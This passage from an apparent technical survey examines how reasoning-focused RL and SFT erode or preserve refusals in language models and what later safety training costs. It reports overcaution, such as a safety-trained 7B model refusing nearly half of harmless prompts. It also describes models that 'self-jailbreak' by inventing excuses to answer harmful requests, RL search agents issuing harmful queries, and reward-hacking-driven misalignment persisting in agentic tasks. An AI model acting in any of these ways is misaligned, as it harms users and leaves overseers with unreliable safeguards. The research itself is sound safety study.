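The average decrease comes entirely from the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B pairs. That decrease may not reflect safer behaviour, since the other grader's scores for those pairs barely changed. In the three pairs that started from instruct models, the share of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The clearest increase was in the 32B model on BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about one point. This increase appeared in both graders' scores, although the model's results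 on the other four datasets hardly changed overall.

RL made at least one aligned model less safe, though much less so than SFT did. Starting from the same 32B model, RL raised the share of harmful responses by 4 percentage points, while the two SFT runs raised it by 15 and 34.

That comparison is biased towards RL, however, because the RL models had learned much less and so had little opportunity to forget their safety training. The 32B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3 to 16.7 after RL, or one more problem out of 30, while the SFT models scored 60.0 and 53.3. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, RL raised the score from 81.6 to 82.2, while SFT raised it above 91. A fair test would be to train the same instruct model both ways until the two versions were equally good at maths, and then compare their refusals.

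Cho and colleagues also varied the RL algorithm, the model size and the subject, and judged the differences small. Each comparison used only two trained models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### A bound on the change in safety

Cho and colleagues give a theoretical argument for expecting little change. They treat each response as following one of a finite set of token paths, which are roughly patterns of reasoning. They assume that, for a given prompt, the path r fixes the response's chance of being correct, g(r), and its chance of being safe, s(r). With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the training objective gives each path the probability

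p*(r) = p_ref(r) · w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and E is the average over the reference model's paths. Paths that often lead to correct answers become more likely. The resulting change in average safety is

E*[s] − E[s] = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Suppose the reference model takes a cautious path, which is always safe, 80% of the time and a compliant path, which is never safe, 20% of the time. If both paths have the same weight w, safety stays at 80%. If the compliant path earns enough extra reward to have three times the weight, its probability rises to 0.6/1.4, or 43%, and safety falls to 57%.

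The second assumption is that correctness and safety are statistically independent across paths, which makes the covariance zero and leaves safety unchanged. Without this assumption, Cho and colleagues prove only that the change in safety is no larger than √χ²(p*‖p_ref), where χ² is another measure of the distance between two distributions. This bound is weak. If training moves all the probability onto a set of paths that the reference model took half the time, χ² is 1, and the bound allows safety to fall from 1 to 0.

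The proof also solves for the best policy on each prompt separately. Maths RL gives no reward on harmful requests, so the best policy on those prompts is the reference model. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on maths can change its response to a harmful request. The theory leaves out this spillover, which is what a developer would worry about.

### Models that reason their way past a refusal

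Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much larger losses of safety. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from. The reasoning models' training data covered maths, science, puzzles and code, and contained nothing harmful. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, a stricter standard than the HarmBench classifier's, which may partly explain the high rates.

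Most of the models with a known training method were trained by SFT, including the s1.1 family, whose 32B model also did badly in Cho and colleagues' tests. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning was trained with both SFT and RL. Yong and Bach list two models as trained by RL, but NVIDIA built one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, on a model already trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output, so its failures could come from the SFT.

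That leaves UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, trained by RL on 47,000 maths examples, as the only apparently clean case. It is a reason not to assume that RL is always safe. But Yong and Bach identify its starting model only as Qwen3, so it is unclear how much safety training that model had, and a single model is weak evidence about RL in general.

One way these models fail is "self-jailbreaking", in which their reasoning first notes that a request is harmful, then adds an excuse for answering it that the user never gave. If the request is for ways to steal customers' card details, for example, the excuse may be that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the problem.

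The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. The failure was in acting on that classification. This failure may also explain an earlier finding, which Yong and Bach cite, that reasoning models are much safer when forced to answer without thinking first.

Yong and Bach looked for directions in the 7B s1.1 model's internal activations that correspond to compliance and to perceived harmfulness. Across 102 examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, keeping the preceding reasoning the same, both measures barely changed. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness restored refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses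 affect the answer, at least in this SFT model.

Tests of general knowledge would have missed the damage. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted the questions that models answered correctly before a training stage but incorrectly afterwards, with a correction for guessing. They found minimal forgetting in the s1.1 models.

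Yong and Bach retrained the 7B model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into its 1,000 science and puzzle examples. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss of reasoning performance. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking excuse, but the model refused anyway. Mixing safety examples into reasoning training is an alternative to adding safety training afterward, although this experiment tested it only with SFT.

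### Why RL may forget less than SFT

RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just generated. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this is why models forget less under RL than under SFT.

"RL's Razor" describes training a 3B instruct model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compares SFT and RL models that had become equally good at the new task. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after maths training. Cho and colleagues' study lacked this matched comparison, but the benchmarks in "RL's Razor" covered knowledge, coding and instruction following and did not test refusals.

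Forgetting increased with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task. A developer could monitor this divergence during training without any data from the old tasks. The relationship had an R² of 0.96 in an image-classification network small enough to train many times. It was weaker but still strong in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

A short derivation shows why on-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to one problem, and let P be its chance of answering correctly. Discarding the wrong responses and keeping the right ones in their original proportions gives a distribution q₀. For any other distribution q that contains only correct responses,

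KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q₀) − log P

The last term is the same for every q, so q₀ is the closest perfect solution to the original model. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, solving it every time requires a KL of at least log 4, or 1.39. Imitating another model's correct solutions adds KL(q ‖ q₀), which can be very large. RL with a reward of 1 or 0 pushes the model towards q₀ instead.

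Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL of this kind converges to the closest perfect policy even without a KL penalty. One condition is that the possible policies form a convex set, which is not generally true of neural networks. The proof also measures closeness by KL(new ‖ old), which predicted forgetting in the image experiment slightly less well than the best predictor, KL(old ‖ new) (R² of 0.93 versus 0.96).

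Their experiments also support the argument. In the image task, they could calculate the perfect set of labels closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion, and their tests did include safety. They trained instruct models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested each model on the other two tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. The table shows the average drop in score across these five tests, in percentage points, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

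| Model and training task | Fall after SFT | Fall after RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, Llama gained 60.4 points from RL and 25.5 from SFT, so the RL models had not simply learned less. For the question of safety, the main weakness is that the scores are averaged over five tests. A mean fall of 3.4 points could be a fall of 17 points on one safety test and no change on the other four.

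The samples also have to be fresh. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct responses that the model had written before training began, the model still forgot a lot. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. Qwen3's self-written thinking examples stayed fixed throughout the fusion stage, which may be why they didn't fully protect its reasoning.

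RL can protect old abilities even though it tends to concentrate probability on a few responses. Lambert attributes the difference between RL and SFT to where their training samples come from. SFT learns from samples of the target distribution and has to cover all of it, while RL learns from samples of the model's own distribution. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with simple bell curves. When the starting model had separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task, RL moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while SFT took probability from the old peak. When the starting model had only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. An instruct model that already solves some maths problems is probably closer to the two-peak case.

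Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues report that KL from the initial model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. Drift on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace testing refusals. The preference scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade stayed stable through later reasoning RL, which fits the general pattern, but those scores don't measure refusals either.

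### What the KL penalty protects

Developers often omit the KL penalty from reasoning RL, and some now omit it from safety training too. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes an RL recipe with safety and maths rewards and no KL penalty.

The evidence that removing the KL penalty causes forgetting is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one and saw little forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero and found similar results, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Cho and colleagues gave their 32B instruct model a penalty ten times as strong as their 7B one's (β of 0.001 against 0.0001), but the 32B model's share of harmful responses rose more. The usual settings therefore don't guarantee that safety training is preserved, though one maths run at each size is too little to show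 that a stronger penalty is useless.

One reason is that the penalty applies only to the training prompts, so in a maths stage it doesn't directly protect refusals. On-policy sampling has the same limitation. It keeps the model close to its old behaviour on maths, which often keeps it close on other prompts too but doesn't guarantee it.

### Search agents and a reward that conflicts with refusals

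The protection is weakest when the reward favours behaviour that safety training discouraged. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied models trained by RL to answer questions with a search engine. They started from instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The models trained on harmless questions and were rewarded for giving a correct final answer in the right format. This reward can be checked as easily as one for maths, so the training is reasoning RL with a tool added.

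On ordinary harmful requests, the RL models' refusal scores were within one point of the instruct models' for both Qwen and Llama. The RL models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of the act. The Llama model was already less reliable, and still issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

The difference was much larger in conditions where the model started searching before it could refuse. The instruct models then more often stopped or searched for something safe, while the RL models went on to make a series of harmful queries. The largest falls were 23.8% for refusal, 31.8% for the safety of the whole response and 69.6% for the safety of the queries. The pattern held for both model families, all four sizes, web and local search, and two RL algorithms. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO, an older method. A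 language model did the grading, but its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 100 requests.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives. RL rewards queries that closely match the user's request because they are a good way to find the right answer, but safety training had taught the model to replace a harmful request with a different query. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while search safety in these conditions fell. In Cho and colleagues' terms, success and safety were no longer independent. The objective Yang and colleagues describe includes a KL penalty, but it applied to harmless questions, where searching directly for what the user asked is the right behaviour.

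Their remedy changes the reward. Before training, they find a direction in the instruct model's activations that separates harmful searches from safe ones. During RL, a frozen copy of the instruct model processes each response up to the start of its search, and the reward becomes

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d)

where h is the activation at that point, d is the harmful direction, both scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This returned search safety to the instruct model's level with little loss of accuracy, and added only 0.3% to the computing cost of a step. It needed no harmful training examples, because roughly a tenth of the harmless queries fell slightly on the harmful side of the boundary and so provided a signal.

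A penalty along a random direction had no effect, which suggests the method works for the intended reason. But Yang and colleagues tested the method under the same conditions they had used to find the problem, so it may be less effective against a user who tries to get around it.

### Losses outside safety, and a remedy

Narrow RL can also damage abilities other than refusal. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026, first released in October 2025), Phan, Yang and colleagues studied general abilities in models that handle images and text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by RL on reasoning problems alone, without a KL penalty. Its score on LISA, a test of picking out the part of an image that a description refers to, fell from 65.13 to 57.58.

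The score on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, fell by less than a point. Scores on the other seven benchmarks rose, including those on two that mostly test perception. An average over all nine would have shown only an improvement.

Their remedy, RECAP, mixes general data back into training, a form of replay, and adjusts how much each objective counts. For each objective k, it calculates a priority s_k from how much the loss has fallen recently and how much it fluctuates. The weight is then

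λ_k = K · exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

where K is the number of objectives and T controls how strongly the weights differ. A reward for correct formatting, for instance, soon reaches its maximum and then loses weight to harder objectives.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LISA | MathVerse (visual maths) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.13 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 40.74 |
| General data, equal weights | 65.18 | 36.07 |
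| General data, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.08 | 33.98 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 40.83 |

Adding general data was enough to prevent the loss on LISA. Adding a KL penalty as well brought no further benefit there and slowed progress in maths. Phan and colleagues didn't test the penalty without the general data, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

RECAP kept the gains in both areas, but it adjusted the weights rather gently. After about 100 steps, most objectives had similar recent progress, and their fluctuation ranged from about 0 to 0.3. With T at its default of 5, the largest weight would then exceed the smallest by only about 6%. Weights could differ more early in training. Still, it is a little surprising that such small changes account for the whole advantage over equal weights, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

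RECAP could in principle include safety data among its objectives. Phan and colleagues did not test this, or measure refusals before and after training.

### Training length, model size and tools

Most of these experiments were short compared with the training of a released reasoning model. Yang and colleagues followed their search agents for 200 steps, and Cho and colleagues stopped their own RL runs early, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The length of training could matter a great deal. In Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only run, performance on the perception task fell below the starting model's only after about 100 steps, so a shorter experiment would have shown no forgetting.

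Harmon and colleagues' survey of nearly 30 model pairs suggests the same for knowledge. Reasoning training on a small dataset caused little forgetting in instruct models, but large datasets gave mixed results that no single factor explained. Intellect-2, which was trained with RL on a large dataset, forgot very little but also improved very little at maths. That small improvement makes it hard to credit the low forgetting to RL, as in Cho and colleagues' comparison.

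The largest models in the safety tests had 32 billion parameters, and nearly all came from the Qwen and Llama families. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less knowledge, but the safety results don't show this pattern. The 32B model in Cho and colleagues' study lost more safety than the 7B one, and Yang and colleagues found the problem with search at every size they tried. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that the link between KL and forgetting is untested at the scale of the leading models.

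Agents are the least studied case and the one where RL has had the worst results. Yang and colleagues used only single-sentence harmful requests and one tool, so it is still unknown whether RL for running code or for longer tasks has a similar effect. Their results also suggest that safety tests for agents should examine each action, because the safety of the search queries fell more than twice as far as the safety of the responses as a whole. A test that graded only the final answer could have missed much of the damage.

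## Safety training after reasoning RL, what it repairs and what it costs

Safety training usually restores refusals in a reasoning model that has become less safe, but it can also make the model worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. In published experiments, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to about 31 points on an average of three reasoning tests, and much of this variation seems to come from what the safety stage contains.

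### Measuring the tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Safety Tax*. Researchers had studied a similar "alignment tax" in ordinary language models since 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Huang and colleagues used SFT to train each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They modelled this sequence on DeepSeek-R1's but departed from it substantially by using only harmful requests in the safety stage, whereas R1's final stage kept maths and code in its batches.

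They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the model reasons at length about the request before declining. To measure harm, they gave each model 1,000 unseen BeaverTails prompts and had a moderation model judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B and the instruct model it came from.

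| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. The resulting model did worse than the original instruct model on all three tests. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but the model trained with it still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the instruct model.

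Results for the other two models show how much the effect depends on the combination of model and data. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8.1 points without making it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, so the text was close to what the model already produced. This explanation fits Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting.

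Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, define the tax formally. Let θ₀ be the model before safety training and θ the model after it. Average reasoning reward is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where x is a harmless reasoning problem, y is the model's response and R is its reward. The tax is

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

By this definition, with accuracy as the reward, the loss for s1.1-32B was 0.071 after training on SafeChain and 0.309 after training on DirectRefusal. Because J is an average, a gain in maths can hide a loss in coding. The formula also leaves out needless refusals, which matter to users at least as much as a few points on a maths test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss more broadly, as any decline in general performance, including conversation. It also calls the loss inevitable, but later results make that doubtful.

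### Why the loss was so large in 2025

The safety data contained no maths and no harmless prompts, so training did not reward the model for continuing to reason well or for answering ordinary questions. DirectRefusal also taught the model to stop thinking after one sentence. The model may have done the same on maths problems, but Huang and colleagues did not report the length of its maths responses. Brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

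The safety gain is also hard to interpret. One of the harmful questions Huang and colleagues use as an illustration asks for the "f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model worked out an answer, and the DirectRefusal model declined. A model that declines this question may also decline many harmless ones, but Huang and colleagues did not test for that.

They caution that their findings might not apply to safety training by RL. Large developers mostly use RL for this stage, so the findings are best read as a warning about narrow SFT at the end of a pipeline.

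### Capability first, then capability and safety together

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline with no safety-only stage. The lab started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles images and text, and fine-tuned it on reasoning examples before running four stages of RL. The first stage trained general capability. The second trained general capability, safety and values (moral judgement and social norms) together. The third shortened the model's reasoning while keeping safety rewards, and the fourth taught it to search for information.

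The lab gives several reasons for this order. It had observed that safety tends to degrade when a model is later trained on complex tasks. General reasoning needs long chains of thought, while safety tasks are usually simpler, so the lab wanted to establish the harder skill before the easier one could overwrite it. It also expected a more capable model to recognise risks better in complicated requests. The lab doesn't report how much safety degraded. In the text models that Cho and colleagues tested, reasoning RL eroded refusals only slightly, so the loss of safety may be a weaker reason for this order than the lab's account suggests, at least for pipelines that use RL throughout.

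The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R_visual + w₂R_helpful + w₃R_format + w₄R_task

R_visual rewards attention to the relevant parts of an image. R_helpful rewards useful answers to harmless prompts and careful ones to risky prompts. R_format checks that the response has a reasoning section. R_task uses separate reward models for safety, values and knowledge prompts. The knowledge model also penalises correct answers that look like lucky guesses. The lab kept the weights similar so that no term would dominate.

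SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2 on four safety benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. One of these benchmarks tests whether a model accepts harmless prompts, and the acceptance rate rose from 91.2% to 99.2%. The average on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 68.9, but the IFEval score for instruction following fell from 86.3 to 74.9. Shanghai AI Lab describes this as no significant drop, which is hard to accept when the 11.4-point loss is larger than the 7.7-point average gain in reasoning.

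These comparisons do not measure the safety tax, because they do not use the model at the end of stage 1 as θ₀. If stage 1 had added 12 points to the reasoning score and stage 2 had removed 4, the finished model would still outscore Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The lab plots safety and capability rising together during training, which suggests that any loss was not large, but its tables give no scores for the checkpoint between the two stages.

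The jailbreak results also need some discounting. Under attacks spread over several turns, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses 90.2% of the time, versus 60.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The lab scored these responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. When staff read a sample of the conversations, they found harmful answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

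*CoSMo-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly the same two-stage method as SafeWork-R1, and several people worked on both. Its main model, CoSMo-R1, has exactly the same scores as SafeWork-R1 on all five reasoning benchmarks and on IFEval. The two reports are therefore not independent and amount to one result.

*CoSMo-RL* includes an ablation, in which Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what changed. MSSBench pairs requests with images that make them either safe or unsafe to answer, and the table gives the percentage of each kind that the model handled correctly.

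| Training | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.50 | 55.33 | 70.92 |
| Without R_helpful | 94.17 | 44.00 | 69.09 |
| Without R_visual | 89.17 | 38.50 | 63.84 |
| Without either | 69.83 | 71.00 | 70.42 |
| Images first, then text | 98.17 | 23.33 | 60.75 |
| Text first, then images | 96.00 | 32.00 | 64.00 |

Removing both rewards barely changed the average, but it made the model far more cautious. Training on images and text one after the other produced permissive models in either order, while mixing them gave a better balance. This is some evidence for mixing kinds of data within a stage.

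The case for training capability before safety rests on the lab's reasons and on the quality of the finished models, because the ablation does not show that this order is better. Neither report includes a run with the reverse order, or one that trains on everything together from the start. Ding and colleagues write that their ablations confirm the need for staged optimisation, but every run includes the capability stage.

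The most useful comparison with Huang and colleagues is a text-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which could already reason well before Ding and colleagues applied their method to it. Harmful responses on StrongReject, a set of dangerous requests, fell from 62.0% to 0.2%, and acceptance of harmless prompts rose slightly. GPQA Diamond fell by 1.0 point and MATH500 by 1.4, while AIME 2024 rose by 7.1 and LiveCodeBench by 8.6. Because these changes include any gains from the capability stage, they show that the whole pipeline does little net harm to capability, but not that its safety training does no harm.

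### Safety rewards applied to reasoning models

*SAVeR2*, from November 2026, comes closer to answering the question Huang and colleagues left open. Sun and colleagues compared their method with several others, starting from reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In the GRPO and PPO runs, the reward depended only on whether the response was judged safe. STAR-1 is an SFT dataset of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning. The table shows the average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

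| Safety training | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| GRPO | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| PPO | 44.09 | 62.10 | 72.21 |
| SAVeR2 | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

Plain GRPO lowered reasoning scores by 0.9 to 3.8 points and raised the share of jailbreak prompts the models resisted from roughly 55% to at least 93%. That is a much better trade-off than either dataset gave in 2025. Better safety data evidently prevents much of the loss even without RL, since SFT on STAR-1 lowered scores by no more than 4.7 points. The comparison with 2025 is rough because these models are smaller and the tests differ.

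SAVeR2 begins with a short round of SFT on 100 harmful prompts, with responses that assess the request before refusing it. RL follows, with a safety reward that sums four scores: whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines written for each prompt. The rewards are therefore a language model's judgements, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o's scores 90% to 94% of the time.

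The batches also contain maths, code and general reasoning problems, and the method adjusts the safety update so that it does not work against them. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss, and let η be the learning rate. Adding the safety gradient to a step costs approximately

−η (g_s · g_r)

in reasoning reward, compared with a step on reasoning alone. The cost is positive only when the dot product is negative, meaning that the two gradients conflict. In that case the method replaces g_s with

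g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the conflicting part. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), for example, the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The safety update keeps its second component and no longer pushes against reasoning.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the total tax is at most

(L/2) Σ η² ‖g̃_s + βg_r‖²

where g̃_s is the corrected safety gradient, β is the weight on reasoning, the sum runs over training steps and L describes how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. Small learning rates keep the bound small, but no one knows L for a large network, so the formula gives no actual number of points.

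The way the method selects reasoning problems also weakens the protection. To avoid removing too much of the safety gradient, the training system scores a pool of problems and keeps those that conflict least with that gradient. This discards the problems that the safety update is most likely to harm. The correction then protects average performance on the remaining problems, which may be less vulnerable than the full pool.

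In the ablation on the 7B model, the correction appears to help modestly. Without it, the model scored 90.60 on MATH500 and 32.53 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.06 and 33.73 for the full method. The LiveCodeBench difference is two problems out of 166. The model had scored 39.76 on LiveCodeBench before any safety training, so it solved ten fewer problems after SAVeR2, a slightly larger drop than with plain GRPO.

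Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR2 to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 15,000 examples and 500 steps. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. They list no maths or coding scores for this model, so the result does not show that the method preserves reasoning at full scale.

Needless refusals are a larger problem. Before safety training, the 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts, averaged over three tests. After SAVeR2, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and rewarding the model for answering them, reduced this to 22.3% but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. The 7B model's main safety scores match those of the version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, so a reader who looks only at the safety and reasoning scores would miss the most serious side effect.

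In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler reward with the same aim. A response to a harmful prompt earns 1 if it is safe, and a response to a harmless prompt earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal. Half of their 3,000 training prompts are harmless. They report that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters kept their maths ability and continued to answer harmless requests.

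The finding by Huang and colleagues that narrow safety SFT can ruin a reasoning model still stands, but later work refutes the idea that a large tax is unavoidable. When safety training uses RL and its batches include harmless prompts and some reasoning problems, the average loss on reasoning tests can be too small to detect. A single AIME problem moves the five-test average in *SAVeR2* by 0.67 points, so its differences of about a point in either direction mean little. The remaining problems are weaker coding in one model and refusals that the formal definition does not count.

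### When late safety training is shallow

A safety stage can also look successful while changing too little. It might change only the first few words of a response, the final answer but not the reasoning, or behaviour in chat but not elsewhere. A developer who relies on such a stage to repair earlier damage will overestimate how much it has repaired.

In *SAVeR2*, RL made the baseline models give safe answers more often without improving their reasoning about the risk much, if at all. One of the paper's benchmarks, Beyond Safe Answers, separately scores whether the final answer is safe and whether the reasoning shows a correct understanding of the risk. On the 14B model, PPO with a plain safety reward raised the share of safe answers from 85.1% to 98.3%, but the reasoning score fell from 38.4% to 12.3%. On the 7B model, GRPO raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 98.8%, while the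 reasoning score barely changed, from 24.6% to 27.3%.

Rewarding the reasoning directly changed this. SAVeR2's reasoning score was 77.9% on the 7B model and 76.3% on the 14B. GPT-4o had rewarded this kind of reasoning during training, so the scores are less impressive than they look, but they show that the plain reward caused the problem, not a limit of the models.

Sun and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained and starting models' token probabilities at each position in a response. The divergence stayed low on general prompts, but on harmful prompts it stayed high well beyond the opening tokens, so the change wasn't confined to the first few words. This doesn't show that the later changes are the right ones, because KL divergence measures only the size of a change.

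*Self-ReSET* trains for depth more directly. During RL, a second model monitors the reasoning token by token. When it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the training system cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores what came before. The model later continues from that point and earns the reward only if it reaches a safe answer. Because the stored reasoning is the model's own and the system discards the oldest examples, the model practices on the kinds of mistakes it currently makes. A model trained this way may be able to stop itself after its reasoning has gone wrong, as it does in the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach described.

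Neither method deals with the gap between a model's behaviour in chat and its behaviour in agentic tasks. Anthropic reported such a gap in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking in production RL. Standard safety training after the RL improved the model's behaviour in chat, but misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. The search agents that Yang and colleagues studied had a similar weakness.

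A final safety stage made up of chat prompts may therefore produce excellent scores on chat tests while leaving problems from earlier RL in place. Moving the same prompts to an earlier stage wouldn't help, because they would still contain no agentic tasks. Both the safety stage and the tests that follow it need to include the settings in which the model will act. If the problems come from a reward that the model can exploit, it is safer to correct that reward during the stage that uses it, as Yang and colleagues did for search, than to rely on later training to undo the result.

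## Preference training before reasoning RL, from Tülu 3 to Nemotron-Cascade 2

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 received most of their preference training after reasoning RL. The Allen Institute for AI put preference training first for Tülu 3 in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, and again for Olmo 3 a year later. For its Nemotron-Cascade models, NVIDIA first tried training on maths and code before preferences, then switched the order and published scores measured after every stage. Those scores show how reasoning RL affected the results of the earlier preference training.

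### DPO before verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three stages: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR, a name they introduced. DPO learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and without sampling new responses during training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, their version minimises

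−log σ( β · [ Δ(y⁺)/|y⁺| − Δ(y⁻)/|y⁻| ] ), where Δ(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

Here |y| is the response's length in tokens and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating the loss merely because they contain more tokens.

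These pipelines don't use RL for the preference stage, in large part because it requires more compute. In a comparison with little tuning, PPO with a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and scored slightly higher.

The RLVR stage used about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half requests with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and any other response earned 0, and training also applied a KL penalty. The scores are for the 8B model. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

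| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |

RLVR didn't undo the gains from preference training, but it was a light stage that changed little else. DPO produced most of the improvement even in maths, probably because its data included about 35,000 maths prompts. The 405B model's MATH score, however, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, then rose to 67.3 during RLVR. A developer who had stopped after the preference stage, or put it last, might have released a model worse at competition maths.

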